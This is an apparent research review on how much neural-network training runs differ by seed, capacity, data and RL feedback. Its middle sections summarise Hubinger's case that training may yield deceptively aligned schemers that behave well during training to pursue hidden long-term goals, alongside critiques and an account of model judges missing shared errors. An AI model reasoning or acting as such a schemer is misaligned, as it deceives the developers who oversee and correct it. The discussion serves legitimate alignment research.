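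This feedback can make separate runs differ when the base model uses different correct solutions about equally often, but it makes runs more alike when the base model uses one much more than the others. Suppose all 16 attempts in the first round use one of two correct solutions. If the base model uses each equally often, one solution gets ahead in about 80% of first rounds, and it's equally likely to be either. If the base model uses one solution 60% of the time, the other gets ahead in only about 14% of first rounds, and with a 90 to 10 split this almost never happens.

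Experiments confirm the narrowing within a run more clearly than the divergence between runs. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of problems with several correct solutions that a program can tell apart. They trained a 3-billion-weight model on five kinds of problem with three training methods, using five seeds for each combination. The variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In Python programming, the number of test problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22. These averages don't show whether runs with different seeds settled on the same solution. d'Aliberti and colleagues do find that different models settle on different solutions, so the problem alone doesn't determine which solution a model settles on. Pooling the answers of two models therefore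 covers more solutions than either model does alone.

The base model often largely determines which solution training reaches. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mathematics data with worked solutions in distinct formats, some in computer code and others in ordinary prose. Reinforcement learning quickly drove each model towards a single format, usually the one that had been most accurate in the base model. One base model wrote 62% of its solutions in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 data set and 28% in the format of TinyGSM, but reinforcement learning moved it to TinyGSM. The researchers then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new base model started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, yet reinforcement learning moved it to OpenMathInstruct1 and it ended up worse at the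 task. The initial mix of formats was therefore a poor predictor of the outcome.

Both sides can use this result. It shows that the same later training procedure led to a different outcome when pretraining differed, but it doesn't show that a new seed would have changed the outcome. Larger models also didn't keep more formats in use. Models with 150 million weights mostly ended up writing TinyGSM's code, while those with a billion tended to settle on prose. But models may not always collapse onto one strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to apply different strategies they had acquired in pretraining to different types of problem.

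Feedback matters for safety when the reward does not depend on a difference that people care about. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the agent asks permission before deleting files in about half its attempts. If asking has no effect on the tests, one run could produce an agent that always asks and another an agent that never does. But feedback can only amplify differences that show up in what a model writes or does. A model that wants gold coins and a schemer that collects them to gain power later would generate the same training data as long as they acted alike and their written reasoning did not reveal the difference, so feedback would favor neither.

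## The view that consistent outcomes may still be the wrong ones

A third view is that how much training runs differ matters less than it seems, because runs can consistently reach the wrong solution. The networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained from random weights all learned to sort images by colour. If a developer had wanted them to sort by shape, every run would have been a failure, even though the results were very consistent.

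### Variance between runs and bias they share

Suppose developers want an agent to ask permission before every risky action. Write t for the rate they want, which is 1, and y for the rate that a particular run produces. The average squared error across runs splits into two parts:

E[(y − t)²] = (E[y] − t)² + Var(y)

The term (E[y] − t)² is the squared bias, which depends on how far the average run is from the target. Var(y) is the variance, which measures how widely runs spread around their own average. If agents ask 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Making every run identical to the average removes only the 0.04. (Bias here means a gap between the result and the target, which an inductive bias may or may not cause.)

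If scale and pretraining narrow the set of solutions training can reach, outcomes will vary less between runs. The average outcome may also shift, but narrowing does not imply that it will move towards the intended solution. For example, a stronger preference for simple solutions helps if the intended solution is the simplest one, but otherwise makes training less likely to find it.

Comparing runs can reveal variance but not a bias they all share, such as the skin-lesion classifier's reliance on the ink marks doctors make. Researchers would need images without ink to expose that fault. A shared fault is easier to study, though, because researchers can examine it in one run and expect to find it in the next.

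### Hubinger's argument when the path matters

Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited text of a talk, that training will probably produce schemers whether path dependence is high or low. He calls scheming "deceptive alignment".

He assumes that training is varied enough that a model can do well only if it understands exactly what its developers want. In one experiment, an agent always found a gold coin at the right edge of the screen and learned to head right instead of looking for the coin. Developers can fix this by moving the coin, and Hubinger imagines that they have fixed every such flaw. Three kinds of model could still do perfectly:

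- An internally aligned model has the developers' aim as its own goal.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model is a schemer with some other long-term goal.

For the case where path dependence is high, Hubinger compares the routes training could take by how many changes each needs and how much each change improves performance. Each route starts from a model with rough proxies for the intended goal, such as moving to the right.

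For a model to become internally aligned, its proxies have to become exactly right before it learns how its own training works. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely because refining an already good proxy improves performance only a little, while learning more about the world keeps improving it.

A model that understands what training rewards, but whose proxies don't fully match it, could perform better by acting on what it knows. In corrigible alignment, the model does this through a pointer, a goal such as "do whatever this person wants". But the pointer has to refer to exactly the right thing. Hubinger compares such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which might not be its mother.

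He argues that deception takes a smaller change, because gradient descent only has to turn the existing proxies into long-term goals. A model whose goal is to collect as many coins as possible over the long run, and which understands its training, can work out that for now it should do whatever training rewards. It then performs as well as its understanding allows. Changing its goal would no longer improve its performance, so training does little to correct it.

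On this account, different training runs could produce models that have different goals but are all schemers. One model's goal might be to get coins and another's to reach the right edge of every screen, depending on which proxies each had when it began to scheme. Training can therefore be highly path dependent even when every run has the same outcome on what matters most for safety, which is whether the model schemes.

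In a comment on Hubinger's talk, Robert Kirk doubts that making a model's goals long-term is a simple change. The model has to be able to plan that far ahead, and some proxies, such as wrapping up near the end of a task, make sense only at a particular time. Kirk also questions whether a model would understand the training objective before its goals matched it. If the model gets better at representing the objective because it already uses that representation to choose actions, its goals should move closer to the objective at the same time. And if it does have a complete representation of the objective, adopting that as its goal might be as easy as making its old goals long-term.

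Pretraining weakens Kirk's point that understanding and goals keep pace with each other. A base model's training text can teach it a lot about machine learning and about what people want before anyone trains it to act on that knowledge. But Kirk's other objections still stand, and Hubinger gives no measurement to support his claim that deception is the smaller change.

### Hubinger's argument when the path doesn't matter

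If path dependence is low, the route training takes hardly affects the result, so the question is which solution training favours. Hubinger considers two biases that he is confident training has, though he accepts that there are others. One is towards simple algorithms, which take little information to specify in the weights. The other is towards fast algorithms, which take little computation to run.

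To compare simplicity, he imagines a model as a picture of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. All three kinds of model need roughly the same picture and procedure, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify the goal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the developers' full aim takes 1,000 bits, an accurate pointer to it takes 100, and the simplest long-term goal takes 20. If each extra bit halves the probability that training reaches a solution, training favours the schemer over the model with the pointer by a factor of 2⁸⁰. A more complicated aim would raise the cost of internal alignment, and perhaps of the pointer, but not the cost of the schemer's goal. (A later section asks whether this sort of comparison is a sound basis for a forecast.)

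A preference for speed favours the aligned models, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning to get from wanting coins to behaving well for now. Hubinger doubts this will be enough. He cites an experiment in which translation models that were only just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data. He takes this as evidence that developers who want capable models will move away from favouring speed.

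Kirk replies that a schemer also needs to represent what training rewards, or it couldn't plan to do well. An aligned model can point to the same representation. In the example above, the pointer might take about 20 bits instead of 100, and the schemer's advantage would disappear.

According to the talk's partial answer, a schemer doesn't need to store the developers' aim in its weights because it can work out that aim while running. An aligned model could presumably do the same if its goal were to do what the developers want. But it would still need to specify whose wishes count and in what sense, and nobody knows how many bits that takes. Kirk's reply therefore makes Hubinger's gap look much smaller, but it doesn't establish which kind of model is simpler.

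Both of Hubinger's arguments, like Carlsmith's counting argument, rely on the claim that a schemer's goal is much less constrained than an aligned model's. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence, so he expects different training runs to produce fairly similar models, and he also expects those models to be deceptive.

He is unsure how strongly training favours deception. If the gap were 10 bits, the odds against an aligned model would be about 1,000 to 1, and ten independent runs would all produce schemers about 99% of the time. Yet he thinks a fairly modest change to training might overcome such a gap, whereas a gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different method. In the comments he estimates a roughly 90% chance that scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments indefinitely would eventually produce deceptive alignment, and 70% for scaling up language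 modelling. He also puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from deceptive alignment at about 60%, an estimate that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, calls "quite implausible".

Another commenter, Alex Turner, points out that data can change even a very consistent outcome. He argues that image classifiers rely on texture because developers train them on small random crops, which rarely show a whole shape, and that they learn shape from larger crops. Hubinger answers that the result always depends on both the data and the inductive bias. Turner's example suggests that different data can fix ordinary faults, but it may not carry over to scheming. Larger crops work because a network that relies on texture misclassifies some of them, and a successful schemer would make no such errors in training.

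### Ten developers with the same chance of failure

Consistency also changes how failures are distributed across developers. Suppose ten developers each have a 30% chance of producing a bad model. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one model is bad is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If all ten share one outcome, the chance falls to 30%, but a failure affects all ten. The middle column below assumes that outcomes are equally likely to be shared or independent.

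| | Independent | Even chance of either | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one bad model | 97% | 64% | 30% |
| Six or more bad models | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| Ten bad models | 0.0006% | 15% | 30% |
| Expected number of bad models | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Whether shared or independent outcomes are safer depends on how bad models cause harm. If a single bad model can cause a catastrophe, shared outcomes are much safer. But independent outcomes may be safer if good models can catch or contain bad ones, since some models will nearly always turn out good.

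If outcomes are independent, the 30% is how often training goes wrong. But training either always goes wrong or never does if all the models share one outcome, and the 30% is then our uncertainty about which. In that case, training more models wouldn't improve the odds, though catching one schemer would be strong evidence that the other nine are schemers too.

The same reasoning applies when one model checks another's work, because a second model that misses the same problems as the first adds nothing.

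### Evidence that capable models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. Their measure, CAPA, starts with the probability that two models would choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. It then corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

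CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. With 70% accuracy on four-option questions, they would agree 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 52% of the time. If two real models with that accuracy agree 64% of the time, their CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

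Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models from a public leaderboard, using two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. One alternative measure, which compares the models' probabilities without correcting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

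Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 42.3% across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

More accurate models agreed more often, even after controlling for whether they came from the same company. On Helm, the regression predicts about 74% agreement between two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. The effect was smaller on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the same increase in accuracy raised agreement by about 5 points and sharing an architecture raised it by nearly 8.

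Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. With 20 firms choosing at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the 20% figure isn't a pure measure of shared error.

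### Other explanations for the pattern

Capable models may share mistakes partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. On a question with three wrong options, two weak models that guess among them will pick the same one a third of the time. If two stronger models both rule out the same two wrong options, they will always agree when both are wrong, even if they have nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on the hardest questions. This suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the trend, but difficulty doesn't measure how tempting a question's wrong answers are.

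Shared data is another likely cause. Goel and colleagues found a steeper trend among models with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, and they suggest that developers may have used similar examples. The CAPA between a Falcon3 model with 7 billion weights and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.04 for the base models but 0.17 for their instruction-tuned versions. Architecture may matter too. A Falcon3 model built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, reached only 0.07 with the same Llama model after instruction tuning. This comparison covers very few models, however.

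Some models also share a base model. The Hugging Face leaderboard includes many that individuals fine-tuned from a company's model, and controls for company and architecture may not capture all of these connections. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two, but an undisclosed one seems likely given how closely they agree.

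Neither study isolates the effect of scale. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, model size had almost no association with agreement once the regression accounted for accuracy and the other factors. But larger models tend to be more accurate, so controlling for accuracy may hide much of the effect of size. Both studies also compare finished models that differ in many ways at once, so they can't show how much two runs of one training procedure would differ.

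Whatever its cause, the overlap in models' mistakes already affects how well they can check one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that nine models acting as judges all gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model, rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

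## Whether added capacity removes divergent solutions or makes room for them

A larger network can represent everything a smaller one can. If we add a thousand neurons to one layer of a trained network and set their outgoing weights to zero, the network's outputs don't change. Every solution that fitted the training data is therefore still available, and the extra neurons allow many new ones. Since the set of compatible solutions grows with capacity, we might expect larger networks to reach more varied solutions.

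The effect of added capacity on divergence depends on which solutions training reaches. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) argues that the usual measures of capacity are misleading because they don't account for how likely training is to produce each function. It proposes counting only the functions that a training procedure produces with at least some minimum probability, which are roughly the reachable solutions. This smaller set could shrink even as the set of functions that fit the training data grows.

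### More weights than examples

Linear regression shows how added capacity can make room for divergent solutions. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of input features. If the model has more weights than training examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. With 100 examples and 150 weights, the weights can change in 50 independent directions without affecting any training output. With 10,000 weights, they can change in 9,900. These changes do affect the output on most new inputs, so the larger model has far more ways to fit the same data.

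Gradient descent never moves the weights in these directions. Each update is a combination of the training inputs, so it changes the weights only in the 100 directions that affect the training outputs. In every other direction, the weights keep their random starting values. Neal and colleagues draw each starting weight with a variance of 1/N and show that the seed then adds a variance of

(1/N)‖P⊥x‖²

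to the output on an input x, where P⊥x is the part of x that lies in the directions training leaves alone. If x has length 1, this is at most 1/N, so the standard deviation across seeds is at most 0.08 with 150 weights and 0.01 with 10,000. Adding weights makes the compatible set vastly larger, yet it brings the runs closer together.

However, this result depends heavily on the length of x. If each feature has a typical size of 1, the squared length of x is about N instead of 1. The variance for a new input unrelated to the training examples is then about (N − m)/N, which rises from 0.33 with 150 weights to 0.99 with 10,000, so the runs move further apart as the model grows. The number of solutions that fit is the same in both calculations, and only the size of the features differs.

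### Two ways to scale a wide network

The same issue arises in a neural network with one hidden layer of n neurons. Before training, each neuron contributes an independent random amount to the output, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 across seeds. If the output is the average of these contributions, its standard deviation is 1/√n, which is 0.1 with 100 neurons and 0.01 with 10,000. If the output is instead their sum divided by √n, its standard deviation is 1 at any width.

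Theorists have studied both choices in the limit as n goes to infinity. Averaging leads to the mean-field limit. Two runs of a very wide network start with different individual neurons but almost the same mixture of neurons, much as two large random samples of voters contain about the same share of each party's supporters. Training changes each neuron in a way that depends on its weights and the network's output. Since the outputs nearly match, similar neurons in the two runs change in similar ways, and the runs stay close. In the limit, the random draw of initial weights no longer affects the function the network learns.

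Dividing by √n leads to the neural-tangent limit. Here each weight hardly moves during training, but the many small changes add up to a large change in the output. Theorists call this lazy training. The trained network computes approximately

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ cᵢK(x, xᵢ)

where f₀ is the random function that the network computes before training and K(x, xᵢ) measures how much a training step on example xᵢ changes the output on x. The numbers cᵢ take whatever values make the network fit its training examples. As width grows, K becomes the same for every seed, but f₀ does not. Close to the training examples, the correction cancels f₀ and the runs agree. On inputs that the training examples barely affect, f₀ survives and the runs keep disagreeing, however wide the network is.

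So a very wide network could still leave off-distribution behaviour undetermined under neural-tangent scaling, but not under mean-field scaling. Developers can remove this difference by making the initial output close to zero, which *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) assumes in its analysis of lazy networks. The paper builds on work by Geiger and colleagues, who argued that the variance due to initial weights falls in inverse proportion to width. Doubling the width would then reduce the standard deviation by about 30%.

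Even under mean-field scaling, the argument applies to a fixed amount of training. Training can amplify small differences between runs, for example through the feedback in reinforcement learning. Suppose the gap between two runs grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1,000 steps. A gap of 0.01 takes about 4,600 steps to reach 1, and a gap of 0.001 takes about 6,900. If making the network 100 times wider reduces the starting gap from 0.01 to 0.001, it delays the split by only about 2,300 steps. Width may do little to make runs agree in these cases.

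### Measuring the spread at different widths

Neal and colleagues tested the effect of width on networks with one hidden layer. They split the variance of a network's output into two parts:

Var(output) = E_S[Var_O(output | S)] + Var_S(E_O[output | S])

S is the training sample and O is the randomness in training, such as the initial weights. The first term is the spread across seeds when the sample is fixed. The second is how much the average over seeds shifts when the sample changes.

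At each width, 100 networks were trained, using ten seeds on each of ten training samples. On CIFAR-10 and on a set of photographs of house numbers, the spread across seeds fell with width once the networks had more than enough capacity for the data. The variance due to the choice of training sample rose slowly and then levelled off. In another experiment, networks were trained on 80 points from a noisy sine wave, and the 100 learned curves were visibly closer together with 10,000 neurons than with 15. Bias also fell, so the wider networks didn't produce more similar results merely because they had learned less.

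These networks started from PyTorch's default weights, whose variance is inversely proportional to width. This resembles dividing by √n, so averaging at the start can't fully explain the result. Under the neural-tangent account, the spread across seeds should level off above zero, and at a higher level on unfamiliar inputs. Neal and colleagues measured the spread on ordinary test data, where seeds should agree most closely under this account.

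Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, varied the width of ResNet34, a deeper image network, from an eighth to four times the standard size. They trained six copies at each width, each on half of CIFAR-10. As the network widened, bias kept falling, but variance rose to a peak and then fell. Variance followed the same pattern with other networks, data sets and loss functions. Because the copies differed in both their data and their seeds, the experiment doesn't show how much of this pattern came from seeds alone.

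A simplified model in the same paper gives a reason to expect seeds to produce a hump. Inputs have d dimensions, and a linear network passes them through p random first-layer neurons that never change. Training adjusts only the second layer, using unlimited data without noise. If p is smaller than d, the network can use only a random part of the input. With a very small penalty on large weights, and on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the two parts of the error are:

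squared bias = (1 − p/d)²

variance = (p/d)(1 − p/d)

When p is a tenth of d, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is only 0.09, because all the networks have learned very little. When p is half of d, both are 0.25, since each network has learned from a different random half of the input. When p is nine-tenths of d, the variance is 0.09 again, but the squared bias is 0.01. Both are zero once p reaches d. This is a simple case of the capacity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues.

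### The peak where a network just fits its data

With limited data, runs can disagree most at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network is just large enough to fit every training example. The reason is clearest in the model d'Ascoli and colleagues studied, which also has a fixed random first layer. When the number of second-layer weights equals the number of training examples, there is generally exactly one way to set those weights to fit every example. That solution often needs very large weights, and it changes sharply if the first layer or the label errors change slightly.

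When P is larger than N, infinitely many settings of the second layer fit the data. A slight penalty on large weights picks out the smallest of these, which is much less sensitive to the first layer. In this model, the runs differ most when each first layer allows only one exact fit, and they grow more alike as the set of exact fits grows.

In the calculations by d'Ascoli and colleagues, the variances due to initial weights and to label noise both grow without limit at P = N as the penalty goes to zero. Past that point both fall steadily, while the bias and the variance due to the choice of training inputs stay level. The method is not fully rigorous, but simulations closely matched its results. Strengthening the penalty reduces the peak, as does averaging the outputs of several networks with different initial weights.

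A peak in variance helps explain double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as networks grow, rises near the interpolation threshold and then falls again. Yang and colleagues usually saw no such rise, because bias was much larger than variance and kept falling. When they replaced some training labels with random ones, the variance peak grew large enough to make test error rise.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, looked for the same peak in how networks divide the space of possible images into classes. They blended three photographs at a time in 2,500 different proportions and recorded the class each network assigned to every blend. Their reproducibility score is the share of blends that two networks classify the same way, averaged over 500 triplets.

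They then trained ResNet-18, another standard image network, at widths from 1 to 64, where 64 is the normal size. With random labels on 20% of the training images, very narrow and very wide networks were highly reproducible, but agreement broke down near a width of 10, around the interpolation threshold. Networks near that width split the blends into many small fragments that differed from seed to seed. With clean labels, agreement dipped only slightly.

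In a separate comparison with clean labels and a standard optimiser, pairs of normal-sized networks (ResNet-18) gave the same class to 84% of the blends and disagreed on the other 16%. These networks were about 95% accurate on real test photographs, so two of them could disagree on at most about 10% of those. The wide networks agreed well, but the remaining disagreement was larger away from real images.

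### Structure that differs between seeds

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found that some representations in large networks vary with the seed. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, they trained image networks of many widths and depths and used CKA to compare the representations in every pair of layers within each network. Wide or deep networks contained long stretches of layers with almost identical representations, which the researchers call a block structure. The block appeared in every run they checked, but the representations inside it were unique to each network. Outside it, even networks of different sizes often had similar representations.

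The block depends on the network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same networks on fewer examples, the block appeared at smaller widths. This could mean that spare capacity makes room for solutions specific to each seed. But the layers in the block mostly pass along a single dominant pattern of activity, and the researchers could delete some with little loss of accuracy. So at least part of what varies between seeds has little effect on performance on ordinary images.

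Adding capacity through depth may not have the same effect as adding it through width. Nguyen and colleagues found that, among networks with similar overall accuracy, wide ones did slightly better on photographs of scenes and deep ones did slightly better on consumer goods. Yang and colleagues found that deeper networks had lower bias but somewhat higher variance, and Neal and colleagues did not see variance fall with depth as it did with width. Larger language models are usually both deeper and wider, so results about width alone may not apply to them.

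### Larger BERT models vary more in fine-tuning

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, tested language models that grew in both ways. They pretrained BERT at five sizes, from 4 layers to 24, with ten seeds at each size, then fine-tuned each of the 50 models five times per task. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the share of test examples on which two fine-tuned models of the same size gave different answers.

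| Model size | Same base model, different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mini | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Small | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Medium | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Base | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| Large | 8.6% | 10.1% |

Disagreement between fine-tuning runs rose with model size, while disagreement between models with different pretraining seeds fell slightly. Starting from a shared base removed about a third of the disagreement in the smallest models but only about 15% in the largest. Nearly all of this was invisible in overall accuracy, which had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points across runs.

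The largest models were about 10 points more accurate than the smallest, which left less room for disagreement, so the slight fall in the last column doesn't show that larger models made more similar mistakes. Suppose the error rates were 25% for Mini and 15% for Large. Disagreement could then be at most 50% and 30%, and the observed disagreement between models with different pretraining seeds would be 21% of the maximum for Mini and 34% for Large. Other error rates would change these percentages, but the share would still rise with size, because a 10-point fall in error lowers the maximum by much more than the observed disagreement fell.

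This correction may exaggerate the effect of size. If larger models get all the easy examples right, their remaining mistakes will be mostly on ambiguous ones, where a small difference in probability can change the answer. But even without the correction, differences between fine-tuning runs rise with model size, which is evidence against the idea that capacity always makes outcomes more alike.

Zhong and colleagues also found that on about 0.9% of the test set, the smallest models were nearly always right and the largest nearly always wrong. Some, but not all, of these examples were mislabeled. Changing a model's size can therefore replace one consistent answer with another, and comparing seeds at a single size would not reveal this.

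### Networks that connect without matching

Measurements of the weights can also mislead. Researchers usually treat linear mode connectivity, which means low loss along the line between two networks' weights, as a sign that the networks share a basin. Earlier work found that independently trained networks often pass this test if they are wide enough and the neurons in one are first reordered to match those in the other. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) shows that enough width makes the reordering unnecessary.

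Researchers trained pairs of image networks from different random weights, then averaged each pair's weights. The averaged network was only 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the original pair for VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, and 2.7 points less accurate for ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width. The loss also came close to that of the originals, but only after the researchers rescaled the averaged networks' outputs, which changes how confident a network is without changing the class it picks.

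On its face this suggests that very wide networks all find the same solution. The explanation that Ito and colleagues give is quite different. In a very wide network trained with strong weight decay, most neurons are nearly inactive, and the active neurons in one network barely overlap with those in another. Averaging the weights puts two mostly separate sets of neurons into one network, where they work side by side with little interference. In a network with L layers and outputs f₁ and f₂, the averaged version computes approximately

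f(x) = (1/2)^L (f₁(x) + f₂(x))

With four layers, the averaged network's output is a sixteenth of the sum of the two networks' outputs, so it needs rescaling. But pooling the two networks' predictions would give the same highest-scoring class. Shuffling one network's neurons at random before averaging did little harm, so the result can't depend on matching neurons being in the same positions. With much weaker weight decay, averaging no longer worked well.

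In principle, a network that sorts images by colour and one that sorts them by shape could combine in this way, since both classify the training images correctly. Low loss between two very wide networks is therefore poor evidence that they would behave alike on a blue square. This doesn't undermine the results of Frankle and colleagues, because the barrier in their experiments depended on how long the copies had trained together.

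### How training erases the starting point

The training procedure, like width, can reduce the effect of the initial weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has two weights, a and b, and computes abx. Suppose the data require ab = 1. With very small steps and no weight decay, training never changes a² − b². A run that starts with a² − b² = 0 can end at a = b = 1, while one that starts with a² − b² = 3.75 can end at a = 2 and b = 0.5. Both fit the data, but their final weights still depend on where they began. Weight decay makes a² − b² shrink exponentially, so the starting point gradually stops mattering.

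To test this in image networks, Das and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights in a nine-layer network, using ten seeds at each scale. With plain SGD and small steps, average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training data at every scale. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the gap. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the gap was 4.3 points. Standard, well-tuned training with larger steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images eliminated the gap and reached 94.2% accuracy.

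The total weight decay over the run predicted the outcome better than the number of passes did. Das and colleagues calculate this total by multiplying the weight decay strength by the sum of the step sizes. At a total of 0.94 the gap was still 17.4 points, but at 4.7 it was below 1 point. In the two-weight example, these totals would leave about 15% and less than 0.01% of the original imbalance.

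This is good evidence that ordinary training choices can determine whether a starting point matters. But the researchers varied the scale of the initial weights and compared average accuracies, so the result doesn't show that different seeds led to the same function. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks by similar methods, and the networks still disagreed on about one blend in six. Agreement also doesn't always require erasing the starting point, since Neal and colleagues' runs grew more alike with width even without weight decay.

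### Pretraining and fine-tuning differ in size relative to data

Much of the conflict between these results comes from calling a network "large" without saying how much data it was trained on. Disagreement between runs peaks at a network size that varies with the data set, and adding neurons can make runs less alike below that size and more alike above it.

A language model that is small relative to its pretraining data can be very large relative to its fine-tuning data. The 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was pretrained on about 38 tokens per weight, so it could not have memorised more than a fraction of its training text. If it is then fine-tuned on 10,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each, it has about 40,000 weights per token. The number of weights per token is only a crude guide to whether a network can fit its data, but here it differs between the two stages by a factor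 of more than a million.

Theories of very wide networks therefore seem to apply better to fine-tuning, where many functions fit the data and the training procedure determines which one the model learns. But these theories assume random starting weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a base model, and Zhong and colleagues found that fine-tuning runs varied more in larger models. For pretraining, the direction of the effect is uncertain under these theories, because a model that cannot fit all its data could be on either side of a peak like the one Yang and colleagues described. Comparing language models pretrained from several seeds is a more direct test.

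## Whether larger language models trained from different seeds become more alike

Testing this directly requires pretraining the same language model several times, which is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most detailed public collections of such runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, or 50 runs in total. Every run used the same 300-billion-token dataset of English text and lasted 143,000 steps. The collection includes 154 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) for each run, so other researchers can see when runs become more or less alike.

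### Four phases of agreement

Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds at each model size. They compared the next-token probabilities of pairs of same-sized models at 4,662 positions in text held back from training. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, and averaged it over the pairs and positions.

Earlier studies correlated the models' predictions instead, which can be misleading. Two untrained models make similar predictions because both spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. But the correlation between their predictions is close to zero, because the small departures from evenness are random.

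Until about step 16, the models hardly change. They give every token almost the same probability, and the updates are still tiny because developers raise the learning rate gradually at the start of a run.

Between steps 16 and 256, the models quickly become more alike. They are learning how common each token is, so they give "the" a high probability and "giraffe" a low one regardless of context. Token frequencies are nearly the same in any large sample of the text, so models trained from different seeds make nearly the same predictions.

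Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models move sharply apart. They are starting to use context, and models from different seeds do this differently at first.

After about step 2,000, the models slowly become more alike again, and this last phase takes up almost 99% of the run. They also begin to make good use of long contexts at this point, predicting the 500th token of a text better from the previous 400 tokens than from the previous 50. Other researchers have linked this ability to induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also make training more stable, but their only evidence is that the models start to become more alike at the same time as they start to use long contexts well.

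The loss fell throughout training at every size, even while the models moved apart. For example, if the next token is "Paris", two models that have learned only word frequencies might each give it a probability of 1%. Their predictions are identical, and both have a loss of 4.6 nats. Later, one model gives "Paris" 50% and the other gives it 10%. Their losses have fallen to 0.7 and 2.3 nats, but the KL divergence from the first to the second has risen from zero to about 0.5 (if they divide the remaining probability in the same proportions). In another context, the second model may have the lower loss. Models can therefore all improve while growing less alike, and the bound from excess loss forces their predictions to be similar only once their losses are close to the minimum.

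Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest barely reconverged, and ended training about as far apart as they began. Untrained models already make similar predictions, so this distance is small compared with how far apart two models can be when they make confident but conflicting predictions.

Step size could partly explain this trend, since some of the larger models trained with different step sizes. But models of the three smallest sizes used the same step sizes and still converged to different degrees, so it can't be the whole explanation. The early phases may also depend on how developers increase the step size at the start of training.

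The results fit Huh and colleagues' capacity hypothesis that small networks learn different approximations because they can't represent the best solution. Models of all five sizes trained on the same amount of text, about 21,000 tokens per weight for the smallest and 730 for the largest. Even the largest could memorise only a tiny part of it, so the trend may not hold for models with more weights than training tokens.

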